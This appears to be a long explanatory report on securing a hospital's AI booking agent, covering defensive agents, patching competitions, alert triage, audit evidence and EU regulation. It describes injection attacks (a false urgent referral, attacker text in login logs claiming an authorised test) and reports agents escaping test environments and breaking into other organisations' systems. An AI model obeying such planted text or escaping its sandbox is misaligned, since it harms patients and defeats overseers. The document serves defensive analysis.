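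An agent can also do harm with actions that the rules allow. If the hospital gives urgent patients the earliest free slot, the letter that falsely claims urgency, which no filter could detect, would satisfy every rule. Someone who is really ill would then wait longer. Labels would show that an outsider supplied the claim, but every genuine referral comes from an outsider too. The model may also misread an honest letter. A cap on urgent bookings from one practice would limit the damage from a false letter, though it wouldn't identify the letter as false.

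Doubtful cases usually go to a person for approval, but people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading. Suppose the hospital's agent handles 500 letters a day and each needs one approval. In the test with o3-mini, label checks and hidden variables cut approvals from 48.2 to 18.8. At the same ratio, the clerk would still face about 195 requests a day, or one every two and a half minutes of an eight-hour shift. An attacker might also influence the wording of the request. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the labels and the origin of the data, which an attacker can't change, but leave the design of such screens to future work.

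The hospital can further reduce the number of requests to the clerk by deciding more cases in advance. It could allow routine bookings in free slots, forbid the agent to cancel anything, and ask the clerk only when a letter claims urgency. The clerk would then have few enough requests to check each one properly.

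## Defensive AI agents: finding, repairing and containing

A policy engine can stop the hospital's agent from cancelling an appointment, but it can't find a flaw in the gateway's code or notice that someone has logged in with a clerk's stolen password. Software companies now offer defensive agents, which are AI systems that find, triage, repair or contain security problems with some autonomy.

The term "defensive AI agents" covers three jobs: finding, repairing and containing. In each, the agent observes something, proposes a response, checks it and acts. The jobs differ in what the agent can change and when a person can object.

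| Job | Observes | Proposes | Checks | Acts | Where a person approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and patching flaws | Source code and test runs | A flaw and a change to the code | Rebuilds the program and tests the change | Submits a report or patch | Before the patch enters the software |
| Triaging alerts | Alerts from servers, networks and filters | A verdict: real, harmless or unclear | Compares the alert with other records | Closes the alert or passes it on | Only for alerts the agent passes on |
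| Containing an intrusion | Live logins, programs and connections | A restriction, such as blocking an account | Looks for further signs and consults the rules | Changes the running system | Before the change, or only afterwards if the agent may act alone |

A bad patch does no harm while it waits for review by a maintainer, the person responsible for the software. A wrongly closed alert can hide an attack for weeks. A wrong containment decision takes effect at once, and at the hospital it could stop every clinic from booking appointments.

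### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested automated finding and patching of software flaws in a two-year competition called the AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

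Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Patches took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches. A hospital that used only one of the systems should expect fewer finds and patches.

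DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but a task is only part of repairing a flaw. Trail of Bits, which came second, counts each successful proof of a flaw, patch, assessment of a report, or bundle linking these results as a task in its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $6,650 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws that DARPA counted as patched. A single system would probably cost less per flaw, because several teams often repaired the same one.

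Most teams combined language models with fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Zhang and colleagues later ran fuzzing alone and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Six of the seven competing systems each found 7 to 16 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. The language models were most useful when a recent code change showed where to look, or when an input had to follow a complicated format that random changes would break.

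To repair a flaw, a typical system worked through a loop:

1. A language model reads the crash report and the surrounding code, and writes a patch.
2. The system rebuilds the program with the patch.
3. It runs the input that caused the crash again, and then the project's own tests.
4. If anything fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

A patch that passes these checks may still be wrong. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on one such repair system, distinguishes a plausible patch, which stops the crash and passes the tests, from a correct one. The organisers therefore checked the submitted patches by hand after the competition.

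Zhang and colleagues measured the difference with two coding agents that used models from 2025. Among patches that passed every automatic check, 20 of the 53 from Anthropic's Claude Code were wrong, as were 26 of the 57 from a simpler agent. Some patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without repairing its cause. Another removed a crash from an image library but gave the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, which could be worse than the crash in software that displays medical scans. The two highest-scoring teams did better, but 16% to 21% of their submitted patches were wrong.

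The problem persists in newer models. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing the program's behaviour, and they report a low success rate for both models. All three work for 1Password, which sells security software. They chose hard flaws and sometimes gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, so the success rate for ordinary flaws is probably higher. But real bug reports are often incomplete too, and the result supports having an engineer check an agent's patches before they go into the finished software.

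The competition also showed how easily an autonomous system can stop working. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for second place, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to reliability. One team's system ran out of memory and never recovered, and two others probably ran out of disk space while building a very large program. Several of the researchers belonged to Team Atlanta and others were among the organisers, but the scores come from the official records. If the hospital relied on such an agent, it would need a separate alarm to signal when the agent had stopped working.

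### Results from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Since the competition, AI developers have reported far larger numbers, mostly from their own counts. InformatiqueNews' *Quand l’IA part seule à la chasse aux bugs et vulnérabilités* (March 2026, in French) reports the Google and OpenAI results in the table. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* gives the figures for Anthropic's partners, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) gives those for Anthropic's free scanning service.

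| Source of the findings | Reported result | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep | 20 flaws in open-source projects by August 2025; five in the engine of Apple's Safari browser by November | Google's own count; Apple credited the five |
| OpenAI's Codex Security | 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity flaws in 1.2 million code changes | OpenAI's own count; 14 had entries in the public catalogue of flaws |
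| Anthropic's partners | At least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July 2026 | The partners, in a survey that Anthropic published |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 97 serious findings: 85 valid, 11 real but duplicates, one invalid | Professional testers; Anthropic published the result |

Big Sleep's most useful find came in 2025. Google's analysts had seen signs that attackers were about to exploit a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, but they couldn't locate the flaw. Big Sleep found it, and the developers fixed it before an attack. This is also Google's account, but it shows how human analysts and an agent can complement each other.

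The OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, receives such reports. In a statement quoted by Help Net Security, the corporation's Anton Arapov called early AI reports "appalling" but said Anthropic's were as good as people's and sometimes better. The competition's teams have continued their work, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 real projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

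Finding flaws is now much faster than checking them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that, as of 22 May 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them. Of those reviewed, 1,726 (90.8%) were real. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports and fixed 97 flaws. If the reviewers started with the most promising candidates, the share of real flaws among the rest will be lower.

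The models were less reliable about severity. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports that reviewers confirmed 1,587 of 1,752 findings the model had rated high or critical, but judged only 1,094 to be that serious. A maintainer who prioritized fixes by the model's ratings would often fix less serious flaws first.

By October, the total had passed 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, and people had reviewed about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that looks after Kubernetes, says each report can take hours to days to evaluate. At four hours each, the remaining 23,000 would take one person working full time about 50 years.

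Anthropic normally has people check a finding before reporting it to a project's maintainers. For projects that sign up, OSS Scanner skips that step and sends the model's reports directly to the maintainers, who do all the checking. Anthropic intends it for projects that can already keep up with verified reports, so it speeds up reporting for well-staffed projects but does little for a volunteer who is already behind. The hospital's system probably depends on software from both.

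### How well agents judge alerts

The AI Cyber Challenge included a test of triage in which teams received 13 reports of possible flaws, eight of them valid. One system that assessed all 13 judged ten correctly, and another judged nine. A program that always answered "valid" would have scored eight, so these results are only slightly better than no judgement at all, and 13 reports are too few to rank the systems. The reports concerned source code, and the competition did not test whether an agent can judge alerts from a live network or contain an intruder.

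A drop in alerts is weak evidence of good triage. OpenAI says that irrelevant findings from Codex Security fell by 84% in some code repositories, but a buyer also needs to know how many real problems disappeared with them. If the hospital bought a triage agent, an analyst could recheck a random sample of the alerts the agent had closed, without seeing its verdict.

The closest evidence on containment from a working organisation is Maiti's own report of the audit agent's same-day repairs at the healthcare company. The agent kept backups and verified the result, but it was fixing known types of mistake, and Maiti describes no intruder trying to mislead it.

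### A queue that overflows

Suppose the hospital's detectors raise 200 alerts a day and its one security analyst needs six minutes for each. In an eight-hour shift, the analyst can review 80. The backlog after t days is

(200 − 80) × t,

so after five days 600 alerts are waiting. If the analyst takes them in order, an alert that arrives then will wait seven and a half working days. An agent that correctly closed 70% of the alerts would leave 60 a day, and the analyst could keep up. But if it closed a real alert by mistake, nobody would look at it again.

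The hospital could also let the agent act on the alerts the analyst has no time for. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, model this arrangement. Let r be the share of alerts that the analyst reviews. The system acts automatically on the rest. The share of attacks that it acts on is

D = P_D × (r × a + 1 − r),

and the share of harmless events that it acts on is

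F = P_F × (r × b + 1 − r).

P_D is the share of attacks that raise an alert, and P_F is the share of harmless events that do. The analyst recognises a fraction *a* of the real attacks and mistakes a fraction *b* of the false alarms for attacks. The simulation uses P_D = 0.984, P_F = 0.143, *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.05.

| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|
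| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% |

Having an analyst review every alert removes nearly all the false alarms but also misses some attacks, because the analyst wrongly dismisses one real alert in ten. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that reviewing some of the alerts is better than reviewing none or all of them.

Their equations don't support that conclusion. D and F are both linear in r. If every missed attack has one fixed cost and every false alarm another, the total cost is also linear, so it is lowest when the hospital reviews either everything or nothing. The simulation assumes that 2% of events are attacks. At that rate, ignoring the analyst's pay, full review is cheaper unless a missed attack costs more than about 68 times as much as a false alarm. Limited staff may force the hospital to review only some events, but that doesn't make partial review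 the best choice.

The finding that full review catches fewer attacks also assumes that the system acts successfully on every alert nobody reviews. In the simulation, about one alert in eight is real. The hospital's agent would act alone on 120 alerts a day, and at that rate about 105 of those actions would be mistakes. If unreviewed alerts waited instead, reviewing more of them would always catch more attacks, and an analyst who could review a quarter of the alerts would catch only about 22% of attacks.

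Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that unreliable automatic responses would be a reason for more human review. Their model picks the alerts for review at random, and an analyst who started with the most suspicious ones should do better. The model is useful for seeing what the right amount of human review depends on, but not for deciding how many analysts to hire, because its detectors are invented and it has not been compared with a real security team.

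### The case for letting an agent act alone

The main argument for autonomy is that attacks now move faster than people can review them. When developers publish a patch, anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, which exposes organisations that have not yet installed the patch. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports Google's claim that AI can turn a patch into an exploit with no person involved. An attacker might have a working exploit before a hospital has scheduled the update.

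AI can also help attackers find flaws that have no patch. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reports that an unreleased model found critical flaws in widely used browsers and operating systems and combined them into working attacks. Google and Anthropic both sell AI for security work, but they would gain little from inventing results that other researchers could check once the flaws are public.

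This evidence concerns how quickly someone can prepare an attack, so it mainly supports faster patching. Supporters of autonomous containment also have to show that an intruder already inside can do serious harm before a person responds. That is plausible for the hospital. Someone with a clerk's password could run a program that moves hundreds of appointments in a few minutes, while an on-call engineer might need half an hour to wake up, log in and understand the alert.

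### The case against

A false alarm can cause the same harm as an attack. If the agent disconnects a healthy booking server, patients can't get appointments.

An attacker can also write to the logs that the agent reads. A login page may record whatever name a visitor types, even if the login fails. An attacker could use that field to claim that the next hour's activity is an authorised test, and an agent built on a language model might treat the claim as true. The attacker could also imitate the signs of an infection so that the agent isolates a healthy server, which could shut down booking without a break-in.

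A defensive agent needs broad privileges. The audit agent Maiti describes could log in to all nine machines it checked, which made it the most valuable target among the company's agents. It also ran on the same software as the agents it audited, so an attack that worked on them might work on it. The company limited the agent's account to maintenance tasks and recorded its actions in a log the agent could not change. The log would help investigators afterwards but would not stop a hijacked agent from misusing its access.

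Maiti suggests separating the system that scans from the one that makes repairs, and authorising each independently. An attacker who deceived the scanner through a log entry would then control only its findings. The repair system would still have to check those findings against something the attacker couldn't write, such as the booking system's own records. Otherwise the attacker could use false findings to direct the repairs.

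### May the agent isolate the booking server?

Suppose that at 3 a.m. the defensive agent sees a clerk's account change 400 appointments in ten minutes. An intruder may have stolen the clerk's password, or a clinic may be moving its patients because a doctor is ill. The agent could isolate the server by cutting its network connections.

Let q be the probability that the alert is real, L the harm that isolation would prevent, and S the cost of isolating a healthy server. Isolation is worthwhile if

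q × L > (1 − q) × S, or q > S / (S + L).

At 3 a.m. almost nobody is booking. If L is then 20 times S, the agent should act when q exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. At 9 a.m. on Monday, a wrongful shutdown would disrupt every clinic. If S is then as large as L, the agent should act only when q exceeds 50%. If one alert in eight is real, isolation would make sense at night but not on Monday morning. If only one in 106 is real, as in the earlier guardrail example, it would make sense at neither time.

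The hospital will not know these values precisely, and an attacker who learns the rule can produce false signs at night, when the agent acts most readily. But the formula shows why smaller actions are easier to justify. Suspending one clerk's account is much less disruptive than isolating the server, so the agent can do it on weaker evidence. It could also make the server read-only, which would stop further changes while letting clinics see the day's appointments.

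A reasonable arrangement would let the agent suspend an account at any hour and make the server read-only for 20 minutes at night while it calls the on-call engineer. The policy engine could allow one such restriction a night and restore normal service after 20 minutes unless the engineer extends it. During working hours, when a person is available to decide, the agent should ask before it restricts the whole server. Full isolation should need a person's approval at any time, because making the server read-only already stops the changes. An intruder might still copy records from a read-only server, so a hospital that fears theft more than disruption may want to let the agent isolate the server briefly at night too.

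### What a defensive agent can see

Agents that find and patch flaws are best suited to the ordinary software in an AI system: the gateway, the inference engine, the libraries and the hospital's own wrapper. The AI Cyber Challenge tested agents only on programs in C and Java, while much AI software is in Python or in code written for GPUs, so its success rates may not carry over. An agent can also check the configuration for exposed keys, loose permissions and machines missing updates. A triage or containment agent can monitor logins, network connections and the bookings made by the hospital's agent.

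A poisoned model is much harder for such agents to detect. The repair systems in the competition relied heavily on crash reports to locate flaws. Both the competing systems and the two coding agents tested later failed to repair the same seven flaws in Java programs, four of which were endless loops that gave little indication of their cause. A model with a backdoor gives fluent answers instead of crashing, and its weights contain no faulty line that a patch could replace.

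The hospital's agents can't inspect the cloud company's hardware either. They have no source code for most of the GPU's firmware and no access to the server's management controller. If someone attacked the weights in memory, as Eclypsium did, the hospital's application logs would show only normal requests and normal-looking answers.

If trusted execution works, the cloud company's defensive agents can't read the memory in which the model handles the letters, so they can't look there for an intruder. To check that memory, the hospital would have to run its own agent inside the protected virtual machine. That agent could then read the letters too, so the hospital would have to trust its software as much as the model's.

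## Governance: duties, standards and audit evidence

Someone at the hospital has to decide whether a defensive agent may run inside the protected virtual machine, where it could read every referral letter, and answer for that decision if the agent leaks one. Governance means assigning such duties, deciding which risks to accept, and holding people accountable for the results. A policy engine enforces only some of the resulting rules. It can reliably refuse an agent's cancellations, but people have to decide whether cancelling is too risky for an agent and answer for the rule if it is a bad one.

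The hospital made its riskiest decision, giving referral letters to an agent, before it wrote any rules. This went against the six security agencies' advice. The hospital may have good reasons, such as a backlog that itself endangers patients. Good governance means that a named person with the authority to stop the project has written down those reasons and set a date to reconsider them.

### One duty, from policy to audit

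If the hospital's rule is that only approved models may process patient data, an auditor can't test it until the hospital has made someone responsible for the rule, defined a check for compliance and kept a record of the results.

| Stage | At the hospital | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | No model processes patient data until the hospital has approved that exact version | Staff disagree about what counts as patient data |
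| Named owner | The head of clinical systems signs each approval; whoever tuned the model can't approve it | The owner signs without reading the test results |
| Technical check | The loading program computes the model's digest and stops if the digest isn't on the signed list | A model runs somewhere that has no such check |
| Log entry | Time, server, digest, approval number and result | The entry is false or missing |
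| Auditor's test | The auditor compares loads with approvals and tries to load an unapproved model | The auditor sees only the loads that the log contains |

The policy has to name an exact version because small changes can matter. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, warns in draft controls for predictive AI that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. An approval should therefore cover the template and wrapper as well as the weights, and lapse when any of them changes. In the same draft, NIST also does not expect organisations to deploy a model that misses the quality metrics they have set. The owner can use these metrics to decide whether to approve the model.

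If an auditor picks 50 log entries and finds an approval for each, those loads were approved, but the sample can't include a model that someone loaded without a record. The auditor should also use a source outside the log, such as the cloud company's invoice, to check that every GPU session the hospital paid for has a log entry. Trying to load an unapproved model shows whether the check still works. The auditor can change one byte of the approved file for this attempt and test with invented letters.

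Large organisations have hundreds of such duties, and people usually track them in documents that go out of date. NIST has developed the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a machine-readable language for security documentation, to replace some of this paperwork with continuous automated assessment. The hospital could use OSCAL to link a rule to its check, and software could then report when the check stops producing results, though not whether the rule is sensible.

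Parts of even this simple duty are hard to enforce in code. A clerk who pastes a letter into a public chatbot on a phone breaks the rule without loading any model on the hospital's server, so training and discipline have to cover that case. Deciding what counts as "patient data" also takes judgement, since a letter with the name removed may still identify the only person in town with a rare disease. And the check can confirm that the head of clinical systems approved a model, but not that the approval was justified.

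### What the standards ask for

Two of the best-known instruments contain little about individual layers. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, groups an organisation's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, describes a management system for AI in which an organisation sets a policy, assigns roles, assesses risks, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An accredited body can certify the system. A certificate would show that the hospital has a process for deciding about guardrails, but not how many attacks its guardrail catches.

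NIST's control overlays are more specific. Each adapts SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to one kind of system. The controls in the table come from the January 2026 draft overlay for predictive AI, which covers uses such as forecasting equipment failures or screening job applicants. The last column lists the most similar duties in the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems.

| Layer | Controls in NIST's draft | AI Act, high-risk systems |
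|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Component authenticity | Security appropriate to the risk; no duty specific to chips |
| Trusted execution | Process isolation; nothing aimed at the machine's operator | Measures against attacks on confidentiality, where appropriate |
| Secure MLOps | Baseline configuration; software integrity; provenance | Measures against poisoned data and poisoned pre-trained components |
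| Guardrails | Input validation; output filtering | Measures against inputs designed to make the model err |
| Defensive agents | Automated monitoring; vulnerability scanning | Detection of attacks and response to them; no duty to use AI for it |
| Governance and policy engines | Least privilege; event logging; review of the logs | Risk management, human oversight, automatic logs |

Neither column would require the hospital to use a TEE. Under both, the hospital decides whether the cloud company is a threat, so that decision belongs on the list of risks that someone signs off on.

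The draft is weak on attacks through text. It recommends checking incoming data for commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified", the comparison David C warned against. The comparison does less harm in guidance for predictive systems, which produce a score instead of calling tools, but NIST should not carry it over to the overlay for agents.

That overlay does not exist yet. NIST planned to release public drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026, with volumes on generative AI, developers and agents to follow, and final versions in 2027 if resources allow. In October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed nothing newer than the January outline. The main recent change was to the project's name, because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence"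 instead of "artificial intelligence".

A companion document, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is also a preliminary draft. It applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI in three overlapping areas (Covington, *NIST publishes preliminary draft of cybersecurity framework profile for artificial intelligence*, 2025). The first covers the risks an organisation takes on when it brings an AI system into its environment, which is the hospital's situation.

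NIST says organisations may use "as many – or as few" of the overlays' suggestions as they like, but a contract can make those suggestions binding. If the hospital's agreement with the cloud company names particular controls and a right to inspect them, the company must provide those controls whether or not the law requires them.

### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The hospital's duties under the AI Act depend on what its agent decides. An agent that books slots in an order a doctor has already set is probably not high-risk. If it judges how urgently each patient needs care, it comes closer to the triage and medical device software that the Act may treat as high-risk. If the agent is high-risk, the hospital would have the duties of a provider, including security, as well as those of a user, because it built the agent for its own use.

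The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Some users of Annex III systems must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first using the system, update the assessment when conditions change, and send the results to a national authority. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has published a draft template for this assessment and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. A public hospital with a high-risk system would probably have to use the template.

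High-risk systems must record events automatically, and whoever controls the logs must keep them for at least six months. That period covers Chu's example, in which a planted note led to a fraudulent refund six weeks later. But if a backdoor stays dormant for a year, the logs showing how it arrived may already have been deleted.

The developer of the hospital's model has separate duties, which already apply. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. An EU code of practice gives more detail. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* lists multi-factor authentication and limits on shared accounts among its measures. Protection against theft matters little when the developer gives the weights away, so the hospital benefits more from the duties to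 assess risks and report incidents.

### The Commission's first questions

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

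Press accounts tended to merge two sets of requests from the European Commission. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) connects requests to more than 30 companies with that summer's security incidents. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, those requests concerned copyright and training data. A separate set covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name its recipients, so the number of developers that had to explain their security practices is unknown.

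After the companies answered, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told journalists in Lisbon why the Commission was questioning the two companies again. They had filed the incident reports that the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. In those cases, a duty to report can't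 give the Commission the missing information.

The second set of replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. By then the requests had not led to a fine or a public finding about any developer's security.

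A formal case would have to settle whether the Act covers models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said it does not, unless the model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market, in which case it may not cover the incidents that prompted the second set of questions.

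In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed with President Trump to maintain internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. These are sensible arrangements, familiar from financial auditing. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it by giving its auditor an incomplete record would not be breaking the law. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission can fine a provider just for giving a misleading answer. The practical difference is smaller so far, because the Commission has only asked questions.

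### What makes evidence strong

Suppose the hospital's log shows that only approved models ran last year. The value of that clean log depends on how likely it would have been if someone had broken the rule:

strength = P(clean log | rule kept) / P(clean log | rule broken).

An auditor starts with the odds that the hospital kept the rule and, if the log is clean, multiplies them by the strength of that evidence. Suppose the odds are 9 to 1, which means a 10% chance of a breach. If an independent component writes the log, records 95% of breaches and never records a false one, the strength of a clean log is 1/0.05 = 20. A clean log then raises the odds to 180 to 1 and lowers the chance of a breach to about 0.6%. If the person who would break the rule also controls the log, it will be clean whether or not there was a breach, so its strength is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1.

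The strength of evidence therefore depends on the suspect. The same log can be good evidence about a clerk but worthless as evidence about the administrator who runs the log server.

| Record | Useful evidence about | Worth little against |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account of its actions | Ordinary faults | A hijacked agent |
| The enforcement point's log | The agent, and whoever wrote the letter | An administrator who controls the enforcement point |
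| The cloud company's access log | Hospital staff and outside intruders | The cloud company |
| An attestation report that the hospital checks itself | The cloud company's remote administrators | Someone who can open the server; the chip maker |
| Log digests deposited with an outsider | Anyone who alters the log later | Anyone who wrote false entries at the time |

For the last row, the hospital keeps a running digest of its log, as measured boot does for startup, so a change to one entry changes every later digest. The digests alone give little protection, because an intruder who controls the log server can recompute them all. If the hospital also sends the latest digest to its auditor every hour, a rewritten log will not match the auditor's copy, which the intruder can't change. Only entries added since the last deposit can still be changed without detection.

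A digest cannot be used to detect entries that were false when an adversary wrote them, so the component under suspicion should not be the one writing the log. In the agencies' example of an update agent that cleaned up firewall logs, a copy on a server the agent could not reach would have preserved the evidence. NIST's catalogue includes a control for storing logs on a separate system, but only the baseline for high-impact systems requires it, and the draft AI overlay assumes the moderate baseline. A hospital could therefore follow the draft exactly and still keep its logs only on the system they record, where an intruder would look for them.

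Regulators have the same difficulty on a larger scale. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, objects that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. The signatories, who include several advocacy groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Virkkunen's remarks support their case, since the Commission learned from newspapers that its own information was incomplete.

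Outside auditors are the usual remedy. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance among the field's priorities. Three members of the team work for Irregular, which sells such audits, and they disclose that it could profit from the recommendation. Irregular was also Anthropic's testing partner, and KultureGeek reports that a misconfiguration on Irregular's side gave Claude the internet access it used to break into three organisations. Outside testers with access to a powerful model are part of the system, so their work needs checking too.

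### Inside the stack or above it

Goujon makes governance part of the sixth of the stack's seven layers. In this design, the planning layer proposes an action, the governance layer decides, the security layer issues an authorisation, and an enforcement point verifies it before anything happens. No other layer can widen what the agent may do, provided that the governance layer receives truthful information from intact components. Governance therefore takes part in every action, and attackers can target it like any other layer. Calling it a layer also makes the hospital more likely to fund and test it.

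*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) places governance above the stack. Its "governance control plane" directs eight layers, from source data to the feedback an action produces, and institutions operate it when they design, run and review a system. The strongest reason for this view is that governance determines what the other layers are. The hospital's board chooses whether to pay for a TEE and how many false alarms the clinics must tolerate, but it can't stop a malicious letter because no letters pass through it.

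Much of the disagreement is about what "governance" means. Goujon's governance layer mostly does what a policy engine does, while Darapaneni and colleagues include the institutions that write the rules. The hospital's approved-model list, policy engine and logs form a layer because they work while the system runs and an attack may have to get past them. The board, the risk decisions and the auditor direct the stack from outside, so they don't count as barriers between an attacker and the appointment book.

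Both parts depend on the signing key held by the head of clinical systems. Someone who steals the key can approve a poisoned model, and the loading program will accept the file because its digest is on the approved list. To guard against this, the hospital can require a second signature from someone in another department, which also makes it harder for either signer to approve a model without reading the test results.

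## How the layers depend on one another

The program that loads the hospital's model accepts any file on a list signed by the head of clinical systems, so this technical check depends on a person keeping the signing key safe. Other guarantees also depend on work done elsewhere in the stack. These dependencies are easiest to find by following one referral letter from its arrival to the booking.

### One letter through the whole stack

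Suppose the hospital has installed every layer. Its gateway, enforcement point, policy engine and log server are in its own building. The guardrail, the model and the agent's loop run inside a confidential virtual machine on rented hardware. A family doctor sends a letter about a patient with chest pain.

1. **Arrival.** The gateway accepts the letter because it came from the practice's account. This relies on identity management, so someone with the practice's stolen password would also get this far.
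2. **Attestation.** Before sending the letter on, the gateway checks signed reports from the rented CPU and GPU. It relies on the secret keys in the chips and on the reference values that the hospital approved.
3. **Transfer.** The gateway encrypts the letter with a public key named in the report. It relies on the matching private key existing only in protected memory.
4. **Filtering.** The guardrail scores the letter. It relies on the registry for its own weights, and on the TEE to stop a cloud administrator from switching it off.
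5. **Inference.** The model summarises the letter and proposes a booking. The hospital relies on the signature check to know which weights it loaded, and on the TEE to keep them unchanged since then.
6. **Decision.** The enforcement point looks up the slot and asks the policy engine. It relies on the booking system for true facts and on the hospital's managers for a sensible rule.
7. **Action.** The enforcement point adds the credential and makes the booking. It relies on the agent having no copy of that credential.
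8. **Record.** The enforcement point writes a log entry, and the log server sends its latest digest to the auditor every hour. The defensive agent reads the log later and relies on its being complete.

Security depends on where each part runs. If the hospital moved the policy engine to an ordinary rented machine, a cloud administrator could rewrite its rules even if the TEE around the model worked perfectly.

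### What each layer assumes

| Layer | What it assumes | Which layer supplies that | What happens if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Nobody has opened the server and extracted its keys | None; the cloud company guards the building | A forged report passes, as in TEE.fail |
| Hardware | The firmware has no known flaw | Defensive agents and administrators, who install patches; governance, which rejects old versions | An intruder gets in beneath all the other software |
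| Trusted execution | The chips sign only true reports | Hardware | The gateway sends letters to an unprotected machine |
| Trusted execution | The approved image has no hidden login or leak | Secure MLOps and governance | The report is genuine, but the letters leak anyway |
| Secure MLOps | The loading program is the approved one, and nobody alters the weights after its check | Trusted execution | The signed file sits on the disk while a different model answers |
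| Guardrails | The filter's model is the one the hospital tested | Secure MLOps | A poisoned filter lets chosen letters through |
| Guardrails | Every letter passes through the filter | Governance, through network rules | Attackers use the unfiltered route |
| Governance: policy engine | The agent has no other way to reach the booking system | Identity management and sandboxing | The agent changes appointments without any check |
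| Defensive agents | The logs are complete | Governance, through separate copies | The agent finds no trace of an intrusion |
| Governance: managers and auditors | The evidence from the other layers is true | All the technical layers | The board accepts a risk it does not know about |

Some of these assumptions appear in suppliers' own documents. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists what its protected containers don't cover, including application flaws, attacks on availability, and network and storage security. A buyer can use such a list to ask who is responsible for each item.

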